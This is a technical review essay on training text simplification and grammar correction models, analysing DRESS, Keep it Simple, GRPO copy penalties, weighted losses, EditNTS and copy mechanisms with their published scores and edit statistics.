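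SARI is a better guide, but the model was also trained to raise it, and a higher score can come from any of its three parts. Dong and colleagues report a separate F1 score for each part. On Newsela, the deletion score rose from 62.66 to 71.61, the addition score from 2.73 to 3.08, and the keeping score from 6.98 to 7.43. Since SARI is the average of the three, deletion accounts for 2.98 of the 3.25 points gained. On WikiSmall, it accounts for 13.24 of 13.87 points.

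On WikiLarge, DRESS gained 4.73 points from better deletion but lost 3.29 because its keeping score fell from 75.02 to 65.15. This drop probably comes from a mismatch between the training and test data. In the training data, the simple sentences are about a quarter shorter than their sources (18.5 tokens against 25.2, by Dong and colleagues' count). The test references, however, come from crowd workers whom Xu and colleagues asked to simplify each sentence without losing any information. A model that learns from the training pairs to delete words will therefore remove words that all eight references keep.

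The human ratings give firmer evidence that the output became simpler. Zhang and Lapata had crowd workers rate 100 Newsela test sentences on a five-point scale:

| Newsela | Fluency | Adequacy | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.63 | 2.99 | 2.56 |
| DRESS | 3.65 | 2.94 | 3.10 |
| Human reference | 3.90 | 2.81 | 3.42 |

On Newsela, DRESS scored 0.54 points higher than the plain model on simplicity, more than half of the gap between the plain model and the human references. Adequacy, which measures how much of the original meaning survives, hardly changed.

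### Which edits increased

A sentence can be made simpler without a wider variety of edits. Zhang and Lapata measured the average number of edits needed to turn a source sentence into the output, which allows a direct test of their aim.

| Edits per sentence, Newsela | Plain | DRESS | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 5.96 | 8.53 | 10.26 |
| Substitutions | 1.69 | 1.37 | 3.44 |
| Insertions | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
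| Shifts | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Output length in tokens | 17.0 | 14.2 | 12.7 |

DRESS made 2.57 more deletions per sentence than the plain model and closed 60% of the gap to the human editors. It also made fewer substitutions and insertions, which moved it further from the human figures. Deletions rose from 76% of edits in the plain model to 85% in DRESS, compared with 69% for the editors.

DRESS's output is shorter and so has fewer words left to replace, which makes the share of new words a fairer comparison than their number. Substitutions and insertions together supply 1.82 of the 17.0 tokens in the plain model's output and 1.44 of the 14.2 in DRESS's. DRESS copied fewer sentences whole, but about 90% of its output still came from the source, compared with about 89% before training on the reward and 70% in the references.

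Zhang and Lapata acknowledge that reinforcement learning "encourages deletion", but say that DRESS still performs a reasonable number of other operations, such as substitutions and shifts, compared with the plain model. Their counts do not support a much stronger claim, since shifts rose by 0.02 per sentence and substitutions fell by about a fifth.

The readability scores also suggest deletion rather than easier words. The formula for FKGL, as Xu and colleagues give it, is

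FKGL = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

DRESS's outputs on Newsela are 2.8 tokens shorter than the plain model's. If each output is one sentence, this shortening alone would lower FKGL by about 1.1 grades, and the actual drop was 0.98. The drop therefore gives no evidence that the average word also became shorter, though the estimate is rough because tokens include punctuation and some outputs contain two sentences.

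In the paper's first example, DRESS deleted less than the plain model and reworded more, the opposite of what happened on average. The source sentence, from the Newsela development set, begins "There's just one major hitch" and then gives the "primary purpose" of schooling, which is to turn out "citizens" who have "a wide variety of skills". The human editor dropped the opening clause. So did the plain model, which also wrote "key" for "primary purpose" and "people" for "citizens". DRESS kept the opening clause and made three good substitutions: "main goal" for "primary purpose", "people" for "citizens" and "lots of skills" for "a wide variety of skills". This example alone would suggest that DRESS had learned to find simpler words.

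The paper's other example is closer to the averages. Its source quotes a record executive about people "so burdened by the past" that they could not think about the future, then describes the executive's career. The plain model removed the executive's age and one career detail. DRESS removed both, along with a description of the record company. It also changed "burdened" to "sicker", which is ungrammatical and inaccurate.

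Hybrid, the older system with the highest SARI on Newsela despite its poor fluency, made 10.19 deletions per sentence and only 0.12 substitutions. Training a model to raise SARI on Newsela therefore did little to encourage substitution. Large language models later produced a more even mix of edits without a SARI reward. *BLESS* (2023), a comparison of language models on simplification, found that OpenAI's Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-Turbo made the most diverse edits and more replacements than the others, though keeping words was still by far the most common operation.

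### A separate model for replacing words

Zhang and Lapata knew that some of the substitutions were poor. A decoder can choose a word because it sounds natural after the previous words, even if it does not mean what the source word means. They therefore trained a second, smaller model for word replacement, which sees the source and the attention weights but not the output so far. Because it cannot see the preceding output, it has nothing to go on except the source words in focus. The combined system, DRESS-LS, mixes the two sets of probabilities:

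P(word) = 0.9 × P(word | DRESS) + 0.1 × P(word | lexical model)

With these weights, the lexical model can change the order of two words only if DRESS's probabilities for them are less than 0.11 apart. Suppose DRESS gives "substantial" a probability of 0.40 and "big" 0.32, while the lexical model gives them 0.10 and 0.85. The mixture gives each word about 0.37, so the lexical model's strong preference for "big" produces only a tie.

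Adding the lexical model reduced substitutions again, from 1.37 to 1.11 per sentence, although its purpose is to replace words. The share of unchanged Newsela sentences rose from 11.98% to 15.51%, close to the plain model's 16.25%, and SARI fell from 27.37 to 26.63. The lexical model probably has the same preference for copying as the plain model, because it learned by likelihood from the same sentence pairs, in which the most common "replacement" for a word is often the word itself.

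The extra copying seems to have helped somewhat. DRESS-LS restored "burdened" in place of "sicker", but it also undid the harmless change from "citizens" to "people". On Newsela, it was rated slightly higher than DRESS for adequacy (3.07) and fluency (3.71) and slightly lower for simplicity (3.04). The lexical model is better seen as a check on bad substitutions than as a source of new ones.

### Lost meaning

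On Newsela, the extra deletion came with almost no drop in adequacy ratings, but Newsela is an unusually lenient test of deletion. Its editors cut so much that the references were rated less adequate than either model's output. On WikiLarge, raters gave DRESS-LS 3.28 for adequacy, significantly below the references (3.72) and an older phrase-based translation system (3.63). Zhang and Lapata did not have the plain model rated on the Wikipedia data, so it is unclear how much of this gap comes from the reward and how much from the underlying model.

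In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at what such outputs lose. For each sentence, three crowd workers judged whether the system had inserted, deleted or substituted information, and whether it had kept the main idea. The table shows how often the main idea was lost.

| Main idea lost through | DRESS, Newsela | Reference, Newsela | DRESS, WikiLarge | Reference, WikiLarge |
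|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 32.1% | 42.9% | 26.2% | 3.5% |
| Substitution | 15.9% | 0.8% | 4.9% | 0.9% |

About another 10% of DRESS's Newsela outputs, and 6.5% of those on WikiLarge, were gibberish.

The 42.9% for Newsela's own references may overstate how much information the editors removed. They rewrote whole articles, and Devaraj and colleagues point out that information missing from one sentence may have moved to the next. A model that works on single sentences can't detect this. The reward encourages it to leave out whatever the reference leaves out, so information that the editor had moved may disappear altogether.

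That explanation doesn't apply to WikiLarge, where DRESS lost the main idea through deletion more than seven times as often as the references did. Some of this surely comes from the older type of network. EditNTS, another recurrent model but trained without a reward, lost the main idea this way in 20.8% of its WikiLarge outputs. T5, a larger model first trained on a great deal of other text, did so in only 3.2%. Without results for the plain model, we can't tell how much the reward added.

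Substitution errors, by contrast, are far more common in DRESS's output than in the references, and the model can't have learned them from correct examples. The relevance score was supposed to prevent them but may have been poorly suited to this. Devaraj and colleagues tested five other measures of sentence similarity and found that all of them fell clearly as deletion errors became more serious, with correlations between −0.58 and −0.75. For substitution errors, the correlations were only −0.07 to −0.18. They did not test the sentence vectors in DRESS, but if those behave similarly, the relevance score would drop when a clause was missing and barely change when "burdened" became "sicker". It would then have penalized the deletions that the simplicity score encouraged, with a quarter of the weight, while doing little to make substitutions safer.

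## Later simplification rewards, from 2021 to 2026

DRESS learned from pairs of complex and simple sentences, and its reward discouraged copying mainly through SARI. *Keep it Simple* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) used a reward that needs no reference simplification and gives an exact copy a score of zero. In 2026, a study of Catalan used SARI again and added a penalty for exact copies. By then, large language models did most simplification. They left difficult words in texts for beginners or deleted too much from long documents more often than they copied the input exactly.

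### A reward without references

The Keep it Simple model, KiS, rewrites whole paragraphs of news. Laban and colleagues started from GPT-2 medium, a decoder-only model without special training in simplification, and trained it on 7 million news articles. They used Newsela's paired texts only to set thresholds in the reward, which multiplies scores between 0 and 1:

R = simplicity × fluency × salience × guardrails

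Only the simplicity score works against copying. It is itself the product of a readability score and a lexical score. The readability score compares the drop in FKGL, the school-grade formula, with a target that is larger for harder paragraphs. The lexical score uses word frequency on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 8, where "vigorous" has 3.54 and "strong" 5.23. If ΔZ is the average frequency of the inserted words minus that of the deleted words, then

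lexical score = max(0, 1 − |ΔZ − 0.4| / 0.4)

where 0.4 is the median shift in the Newsela pairs. An exact copy inserts and deletes nothing, so ΔZ is 0, the lexical score is 0, and the whole reward is 0.

The lexical score is less effective against near-copies. Because ΔZ is an average, changing a single word can earn the full score if the replacement's frequency is 0.4 higher. (Replacing only "vigorous" with "strong" would earn nothing, since the shift of 1.69 is far above the target.) The readability target probably discourages near-copies more, because changing one word hardly affects a paragraph's grade level.

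A copy would do very well on every part of the fluency and salience scores. For fluency, a language model checks that the output is about as probable as the source, and a second network tries to distinguish the model's outputs from real news paragraphs. For salience, another network uses the output to fill in about 40% of the source's words, which have been blanked out. In a weighted sum like that of DRESS, a copy would still get credit for fluency and salience, but in a product its zero for simplicity makes the total zero.

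The guardrails set the reward to zero if the output fails either of two checks. The output must be between 0.6 and 1.5 times as long as the source, and it must not name a person, place or organization that the source doesn't. The second rule blocks some invented content, but it also blocks good edits, such as replacing "La Paz" with "Bolivia", and it misses errors that don't involve names. For example, an article about library camps says that 54 camps "were held virtually", and KiS wrote that they "were held mostly".

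Laban and colleagues trained KiS by adapting self-critical sequence training, which compares the reward of one sampled output with that of the greedy output. When the two rewards are nearly equal, which could happen for 30% of samples, the model learns almost nothing. KiS instead samples eight outputs per paragraph and uses their mean reward as the baseline. In tests with four, six and eight samples, each run six times, more samples gave higher and steadier rewards.

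### Results and a test with readers

The table compares KiS with the same GPT-2 model trained by maximum likelihood on 40,000 Newsela paragraph pairs, and with two versions of KiS that lack part of the reward. Coverage is the salience network's score. Lexile is a commercial readability measure that the reward did not include.

| Model | SARI | BLEU | Paragraphs made easier (Lexile) | Coverage | Length relative to source |
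|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained by likelihood | 47.0 | 71.9 | 52% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| KiS | 70.9 | 52.6 | 72% | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| KiS without simplicity | 67.2 | 61.7 | 23% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| KiS without fluency | 71.8 | 61.1 | 95% | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Human reference | – | – | 79% | 0.75 | 0.92 |

The likelihood-trained model appears to copy heavily, since it has high BLEU and low SARI and keeps more of the source's content than the human references do. KiS has the opposite problem and keeps less content than the references. Laban and colleagues did not report copy rates, so it is unclear how many paragraphs either model left nearly unchanged.

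The version without the simplicity score had nothing in its reward to oppose copying, yet in the published example it still replaced "released" with "unveiled" and "surface" with "ground". Some of KiS's rewording therefore seems to come from elsewhere in the training. The version without the fluency score had the highest SARI even though it produced fragments such as "The of..", so a high SARI doesn't guarantee fluent text.

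A test with readers gives better evidence that KiS makes texts easier. Crowd workers read short news articles and answered five multiple-choice questions about each, resubmitting until every answer was correct. They took an average of 174.0 seconds with the original articles and 142.6 seconds with the KiS versions, which is 18% less.

Much of this saving may come from the KiS versions being 13% shorter. If reading time were proportional to length, that alone would save about 23 of the 31 seconds. Adjusted for length, readers were 1.06 times as fast with KiS as with the originals, and 1.15 times as fast with Newsela's human-written versions. This adjustment may be too large, because length and completion time were only weakly correlated (0.09). The result also depends heavily on one of the four articles, about an iceberg, where the average time fell from 208 to 119 seconds. For the other three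 together, the saving was only about 7%.

### Group relative policy optimization

The Catalan study comes from Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*. They trained IberianLLM, a language model with 7 billion parameters, by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from 2024. Like the KiS training, GRPO samples several outputs for the same source and compares each reward with the group's mean. It then also divides by the group's standard deviation. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, a 2025 paper on originality in generated text, gives the formula as

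Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward of output i and Aᵢ is its advantage. A positive advantage makes an output more probable, while another term in the loss keeps the model close to its starting point. If every output in a group is a copy, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that sentence, however large the penalty for copying.

Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues used the reward

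R = max(0, SARI/100 − P_copy) × P_len

where P_copy is 0.5 if the output equals the source and the reference does not, and 0 otherwise. P_len lowers the reward of overlong outputs. Suppose an exact copy has a SARI of 35 and an acceptable length. Its reward is max(0, 0.35 − 0.5) = 0. If the model changes one word and SARI stays at 35, the penalty disappears and the reward is 0.35. (The 35 is only for illustration. Under the original definition a copy can't exceed 33.3, because it earns nothing for adding or deleting.)

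To see the effect of this in training, suppose the model samples four outputs for the expedition sentence, all beginning "In 1883 the expedition", and the reference ends "had big problems". None of the outputs is long enough to trigger the length penalty. The table uses the original SARI, with 0/0 counted as 0.

| Rest of the output | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the copy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
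| encountered substantial difficulties (exact copy) | 0 | −1.71 | −1.69 |
| encountered substantial | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| encountered no difficulties | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| faced serious trouble | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The penalty hardly changes the copy's advantage, because the copy already had the lowest SARI and GRPO rescales the differences within each group. A penalty matters more when the copy would otherwise beat some of the edited outputs. Here, the single copy also pulls the group's average reward below the rewards of all the other outputs, so training would make even the unfinished sentence and the one with the opposite meaning more probable.

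### Overlong outputs

Before training, IberianLLM often kept writing until it reached the maximum length. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues noticed that these outputs often had a higher SARI than the same outputs cut short. Extra text can lower the score for deletion, but it also gives the model more chances to match words in the reference. For example, adding "had big problems" to a full copy of the expedition sentence would raise its SARI from 19.7 to 36.4. Bakker, Vendeville and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 1*, complain more generally that current evaluation measures do not penalize unwarranted extra content.

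The length penalty was meant to keep the model from learning this trick. With ΔL for the number of words by which the output exceeds the reference, and L_ref for the length of the reference,

P_len = 1 if ΔL ≤ 5, and exp(−4 × ΔL / L_ref) otherwise.

For a 20-word reference, a 25-word output keeps its full reward, a 26-word output keeps 30%, and a 30-word output keeps 14%. During training, the share of outputs penalized fell from almost 50% to between 0 and 5%.

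The length penalty can also catch near-copies that the copy penalty misses. The ship sentence has 13 words and its reference has seven, so a copy that only replaces "departed" with "exited" has a ΔL of 6. The length penalty would cut that output's reward from 0.40 to 0.01. But this works only if the reference is much shorter than the source, which is probably uncommon in the training data, ASSET, where editors typically changed only a few words.

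### Results of the Catalan study

ASSET contains 2,000 English sentences with ten simplifications each. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues trained one model on the English text and two others on machine translations into Catalan and Spanish. They tested all three on Catalan ASSET sentences and on iDEM, a set of expert simplifications made for a project on democratic participation.

| Training data | SARI, Catalan ASSET | SARI, iDEM |
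|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.75 | 43.31 |
| English ASSET | 50.41 | 44.50 |
| Catalan ASSET | 50.42 | 42.82 |
| Spanish ASSET | 49.77 | 42.47 |

The iDEM results are more reliable than the ASSET results. The researchers split ASSET by sentence pair, so the same source sentence could appear in both training and test data with different references. On iDEM, only the model trained on English improved significantly, by 1.19 points (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 2.20). The interval reflects variation among the 304 test sentences but not among training runs, since the researchers trained each version only once.

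The study doesn't show whether the copy penalty helped, because every run included it and the paper doesn't report the number of copies before or after training. The researchers had also removed near-copies from the training pairs, keeping only those with a score between 0.7 and 0.9 on BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity. The references therefore nearly always contained clear edits, so SARI rewarded editing even without the penalty.

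### Other rewards and preference training

Exact-match penalties also appear outside training. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track*, generated five simplifications of each medical sentence and picked the best with a scoring formula. An exact copy got −0.5. But the formula's largest part, weighted 0.40, was the share of source words that the output kept, so an output that changed one of 20 distinct words would still earn 0.38. A separate preference for outputs 55% to 85% as long as the source worked against such near-copies. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the generator, this system had the highest SARI (47.43) among the sentence-level entries.

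Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, used a graded penalty for a model that simplifies texts for language learners. They took the words in the source and the output that were too hard for the target level, and subtracted 0.05 times the overlap between these two sets (shared words divided by all words in either set). A model can therefore keep easy words and names without any penalty. Their reward, also trained with GRPO, needs no reference and adds three parts:

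R = 2 × (gain in the share of words at or below the target level) + (meaning preserved) + (coherence)

where the coherence part includes the copy penalty. An exact copy gains nothing in vocabulary but could get 1 for meaning and 0.95 for coherence, or 1.95 in total. For comparison, the average test scores at the two easiest English levels would give the untrained model about 1.99 and the trained model about 2.21, before any copy penalty. These sums are rough because different models judged coherence in training and testing. They suggest that the vocabulary part did most of the work, although even a small penalty may have helped at the start, when a typical output earned little more than a copy. Jeong and colleagues did not test the reward without it.

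A target level can also discourage copying without a separate penalty. In *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mustakova and Sorokin trained YandexGPT to simplify advanced Russian texts for learners at levels A1 (beginner), A2 and B1 (intermediate). They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. They chose the pairs using a scoring model that rated how well each output matched the target level. A copy of an advanced text is too hard for all three levels, but for A2 and B1 an output could also be rejected for being too simple. The best model's outputs matched the target level 87% of the time according to the same scoring model. A human annotator judged 60 outputs by their grammar and found that 75% matched the target level.

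*Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* used preference training to teach models which edits to make. A language model picked the best and worst outputs from sets produced by four models, including itself. The guidelines for one editing policy set a high reward for replacing a difficult word and only a moderate one for replacing a word that was already simple. For whole documents, the judging model compared outputs with an example of the desired editing. On articles rewritten for English learners, deletions made up 64.8% of a Qwen model's edits and 55.5% of a Llama model's before this training, compared with 47.4% in the human versions. After training, deletions made up 43.0% of Qwen's edits and 43.8% of Llama's.

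### Whether current language models rewrite too little or too much

Training on rewards is still unusual in simplification. Of the 48 submissions that Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues (2025) counted in *Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification*, 28 relied on prompting and only four fine-tuned a language model. Most published measurements of how language models edit cover models from 2025 or earlier, which newer ones have replaced. These older models show both faults, depending on the target reader and the length of the text.

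Models leave too many hard words in text meant for beginners. Jeong and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to rewrite English encyclopedia articles using only A1 vocabulary, apart from names, but only 45.1% of the content words were at that level. The instructions also required the model to keep all the information and the sentence structure, which made the task harder. Untrained YandexGPT reached the A1 level on only 8.5% of science texts. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026) also reports that when models translated and simplified in one step, some outputs were faithful translations with only a few easier words.

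Given general instructions to simplify, large models tend to reword more than human editors do. In *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification*, word-level changes made up 37.3% of GPT-5's edits to the articles for English learners, compared with 26.9% of the human edits, and deletions made up only 25.7% of GPT-5's edits. On Newsela, however, GPT-5 deleted slightly more than the human editors. Prompts that researchers have tuned to score well suggest a similar tendency. *APIO* (2025) automatically produced a prompt for GPT-4o that includes an instruction to reduce word changes "significantly", and Condrey told Claude not to rephrase words that were already simple.

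Rewording more than the references do is not necessarily a fault. In *Redefining Simplicity* (2025), human judges often preferred GPT-4o's simplifications to those written by people. A model that makes as many edits as a human editor may also make them in different places. Only 21% of GPT-5's word-level edits to the articles for English learners matched an edit in the human version, even when an overlap of half the words counted as a match. Each article had only one human version, so some of the other 79% were probably good edits that the human editor did not make.

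## Weighted losses and explicit edits in simplification and grammar correction

Reward-based training gives a whole sentence one score, so it can reinforce a bad substitution when the deletions around it are good. In 2018 and 2019, several groups instead kept ordinary training on sentence pairs and changed how much each word or edit counts in the loss. Some wanted to reduce copying, while others worked on texts in which most words were already correct and trained their models to copy more.

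### Favouring simple words

Kriz, Sedoc and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity-Weighted Loss and Diverse Reranking for Sentence Simplification*, designed a loss to favour simple words. They rated words from 0 to 4 by how well each survives as Newsela's editors rewrite an article for younger readers. "Sign" has a difficulty of 0 and "consensus" a difficulty of 4. A regression model predicts the difficulty s of other words from features such as length and frequency. Content words get the weight w = 5 − s, and function words and names get 1. In training, the weights multiply the model's probabilities:

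P′(v) = P(v) × w(v)^α / Σᵤ P(u) × w(u)^α

with α = 2, and the loss is −log P′ of the reference word.

Training can cancel the weights, even though the formula appears to encourage simple words. In the earlier example, editors keep "substantial" 40% of the time and choose each of six replacements 10% of the time. If the model's own probabilities match these frequencies, and "substantial" has a weight of 2 and the replacements a weight of 5, the weighted probabilities are 0.10 for "substantial" and 0.15 for each replacement. But the loss is lowest when the weighted probabilities match the frequencies, so the model has to raise its own probability for "substantial" to 0.81 and lower that of each replacement to 0.03. The paper mentions the weights only for training, and decoding without them would make the model copy more than an ordinary one. Using them at decoding too would make it behave like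 an ordinary model.

This analysis assumes that the code follows the published formula and that training comes close to the minimum. The results fit the analysis reasonably well, since the weighted loss alone gave slightly longer and harder sentences than the plain model, although it also added a few more new words.

The other parts of the system work after training. A beam search keeps 100 candidates and lowers each continuation's score based on its rank among the continuations of the same partial output. This prevents one partial output from filling the beam with near-identical sentences. A clustering step then sorts the candidates into 20 groups and keeps the most central sentence of each. Finally, a reranker picks the candidate with the best average of fluency and similarity to the source. The table shows results for the parts alone and together.

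| System | SARI | Tokens | FKGL | TER from source | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 36.32 | 16.1 | 7.91 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Weighted loss only | 36.03 | 16.4 | 8.11 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Reranking only | 36.47 | 7.6 | 6.42 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Reranking and clustering | 37.22 | 9.1 | 6.49 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Reranking and diverse search | 35.36 | 7.5 | 5.97 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| All parts | 37.11 | 10.8 | 6.42 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
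| DRESS | 36.00 | 14.4 | 7.60 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Human reference | – | 12.8 | 6.90 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

(These SARI scores are not comparable with earlier ones. Zhang and Lapata reported 27.37 for the same DRESS outputs.)

Reranking stopped most of the copying, but it did so by choosing short sentences with almost no new words. Crowd workers rated the full system about as simple as DRESS (3.08 against 3.03 out of 5) but clearly worse at preserving meaning (2.66 against 3.11). Adding a simplicity score to the reranker lowered SARI to 36.30. Better candidates were available, since always choosing the one with the highest SARI would have scored 54.01 without clustering, but that choice requires the reference.

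### Giving corrections more weight

The problem is worse in grammar correction. In NUCLE, a collection of essays by learners of English, only 6% of the words contain errors. *CUNI System for the Building Educational Applications 2019 Shared Task* (2019) warns that a model trained on such data can learn to return its input unchanged.

BLEU would score such a model highly, so researchers score only the edits, as *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) explains. Precision P and recall R compare the system's edits with an annotator's, much as they do in SARI. The usual summary score counts precision more heavily, since a wrong correction does more harm than a missed one:

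F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

A system that changes nothing has a recall of 0 and therefore scores 0.

Junczys-Dowmunt, Guha and colleagues (2018), in *Approaching Neural Grammatical Error Correction as a Low-Resource Machine Translation Task*, multiplied the loss on changed words by a constant Λ:

L = −Σₜ λₜ log P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, X)

where λₜ is Λ if the reference word differs from the source word aligned with it, and 1 otherwise. Suppose a learner wrote "She go to school by bus every day with friends", and the reference changes "go" to "goes". The model gives each of the nine unchanged words a probability of 0.95, and "goes" a probability of 0.20.

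| Part of the loss | Λ = 1 | Λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine unchanged words | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| "goes" | 1.61 | 4.83 |
| Total | 2.07 | 5.29 |
| Share due to the correction | 78% | 91% |

The weight also changes which probabilities minimize the loss over many sentences. If annotators make a certain correction in a share q of similar contexts, and otherwise leave the word alone, the best-fitting probability of the correction is

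p = Λq / (Λq + 1 − q)

For q = 0.30, p is 0.30 at Λ = 1 and 0.56 at Λ = 3. Greedy decoding makes the correction only if p is above 0.5, so a weight of 3 lowers the required q from 0.5 to 0.25. This weight is outside the logarithm, unlike those of Kriz and colleagues, so the model can't cancel it by adjusting its probabilities.

A weight of 3 would be too low for "substantial", because tripling each replacement's 10% gives 30, still less than the copy's 40. The method therefore suits grammar correction better than simplification, because a grammatical error often has one obvious correction.

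In Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues' experiments, a higher weight had the effect the formula predicts. The last two columns of the table below can be calculated from precision and recall.

| Λ | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Right edits per 100 errors | Wrong edits per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5 | 20.8 | 46.6 | 21 | 10 |
| 3 | 59.8 | 28.8 | 49.2 | 29 | 19 |
| 5 | 54.0 | 30.8 | 47.0 | 31 | 26 |

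Going from 1 to 3 added eight correct edits and nine wrong ones, and going from 3 to 5 added two correct edits and seven wrong ones. The 2.6-point gain in F0.5 may be noise, because four training runs of the same baseline differed by up to 3.4 points. Recall rose by much more than it varied between those runs.

Two changes to the training data increased recall without this cost. When the researchers blanked out a random fifth of the source words, which makes copying less reliable during training, recall rose from 9.5 to 15.5 and precision from 70.8 to 72.4. Later they removed correct sentences from the NUCLE part of the data until 15% of its words contained errors, as in their development set. Recall then rose from 17.3 to 20.8, and precision went up slightly again. (These figures are for ensembles of four models.)

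### Predicting edits instead of words

EditNTS, the simplification model of Dong and colleagues, predicts edits explicitly. It moves through the source sentence, predicting KEEP, DELETE, or ADD with a new word at each step, until it predicts STOP. A second component carries out each operation and summarizes the sentence so far, and the model uses this summary to choose the next operation. To produce "In 1883 the expedition had big problems", the model predicts KEEP for the first four source words, adds "had", "big" and "problems", and then deletes the last three source words.

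The training labels come from the shortest such sequence of edits for each sentence pair. Although most of a simplified sentence comes from the source, KEEP is the most common label only on WikiSmall. In the other two datasets, references are so much shorter than their sources that DELETE is more common.

| Dataset | KEEP | DELETE | ADD | Share of reference words from KEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
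| Newsela | 36% | 49% | 15% | 70% |
| WikiSmall | 53% | 31% | 16% | 77% |
| WikiLarge | 32% | 44% | 24% | 57% |

KEEP dominates among the operations that produce a word. It is also a single label, while additions are spread over a vocabulary of 30,000 words, so adding any particular word is rare.

Dong and colleagues countered the imbalance by weighting each operation by the inverse of its frequency. On Newsela, an addition then counts about 2.4 times as much as a KEEP and 3.2 times as much as a deletion. To prevent accidental deletion, the program keeps all the remaining words if the model predicts STOP before the end of the source.

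| Dataset | Best earlier SARI | EditNTS | Gain | Unchanged, DRESS | Unchanged, EditNTS | Unchanged, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLarge | 37.27 (DRESS-LS) | 38.22 | 0.95 | 22.28% | 10.86% | 15.88% |
| WikiSmall | 30.46 (Hybrid) | 32.35 | 1.89 | 11.00% | 0.00% | 3.00% |
| Newsela | 30.00 (Hybrid) | 31.41 | 1.41 | 11.98% | 4.27% | 0.00% |

The paper describes these as gains over neural models without external knowledge, but Hybrid is an older statistical system. On WikiLarge, another statistical system had already reached 38.56, and two systems that used a database of paraphrase rules scored higher.

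EditNTS left far fewer sentences unchanged than DRESS, but it was no better at adding new words. On Newsela, its F1 was 85.36 for deletion, against 71.61 for DRESS, but only 1.84 for addition, against 3.08. On WikiLarge, most of its gain over DRESS-LS came from keeping the right words.

Edit labels alone did not prevent copying. A simpler labelling model was trained on the same labels but lacked the component that tracks the sentence so far. It left 15.97% of Newsela sentences unchanged, almost as many as the plain encoder-decoder.

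Adjusting the loss weights changes how much the model copies. The model kept 84% of the source words with ten times the weight on KEEP, 57% with ten times the weight on DELETE, and 54% with ten times the weight on ADD. In the ADD setting, it also added so many new words that its output averaged 25 tokens. Dong and colleagues reported no quality scores for these settings.

### Training a model to copy

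Mathews, Xie and He (2018), in *Simplifying Sentences with Sequence to Sequence Models*, took the opposite approach on Newsela. In a sample of sentence pairs that they aligned by hand, editors had left 93.9% of the aligned words unchanged. (The figure is higher than the 73% of Zhang and Lapata partly because it excludes words with no counterpart in the other sentence.) Their model has a special copy token, which inserts the source word that currently has the most attention. A second term in the loss trains the model when to use it:

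L = (1/n) × Σᵢ [ −log P(yᵢ) − cᵢ log P(copy) − (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − P(copy)) ]

where n is the length of the reference and cᵢ is 1 if the source word with the most attention is also the reference word, and 0 otherwise.

The new term raised BLEU from 41.5 to 46.4, and pretrained word vectors raised it further to 50.3, but the unedited source scored 53.1. The references differ from their sources by 7.30 edits per sentence. The model's outputs differ by 5.53 without the new term, 4.70 with it, and 3.51 with both the term and the word vectors. The higher BLEU therefore came largely from staying closer to the source, which is a doubtful improvement in simplification.

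Copying is hard to beat word by word because editors leave most words unchanged. In a separate test, Mathews and colleagues gave the full model the correct alignments and recorded whether it copied or changed each of 5,951 words. Editors had changed 365 of these words. The model changed 106 of those 365, as well as 227 words that the editors had kept. It made the same choice as the editors for 91.8% of the words, while copying every word would have matched them on 93.9%.

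Copying is the right default in grammar correction because most words are already correct. Suppose 60 of 1,000 words are wrong, as in NUCLE, and a system changes 90% of the wrong words but also 5% of the correct ones. It would change 54 wrong words and 47 correct ones, so nearly half of its changes would damage good text. A grammar correction model should therefore change a word only when the evidence of an error is strong enough to outweigh the low error rate. Simplification is different because an unnecessary synonym may do no harm, while leaving a sentence difficult is a failure.

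*Improving Grammatical Error Correction via Pre-Training a Copy-Augmented Architecture with Unlabeled Data* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) builds copying into the network. At each step, the model mixes the probability of generating a word with the probability of copying one from the source. F0.5 rose from 48.07 to 54.67, mostly because the model could now reproduce rare words outside its vocabulary. With those words excluded, F0.5 rose by 1.62 points. Precision barely changed (65.26 to 65.54), but recall rose from 30.63 to 33.18, meaning the model corrected more errors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that using a separate component for unchanged words leaves the rest of the network free for corrections.

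They also trained the model to copy sentences that were already correct. For these sentences, they removed the decoder's ordinary attention to the source, so that copying became the easiest way to reproduce the sentence. Before this training, copying supplied 44% of the output probability on correct sentences and 45% on faulty ones. Afterwards it supplied 81% on correct sentences and 57% on faulty ones. The model had apparently learned to copy more when nothing was wrong. However, the correct sentences came from Wikipedia and the faulty ones from learners' essays, so it may partly have learned to distinguish the two kinds of text.

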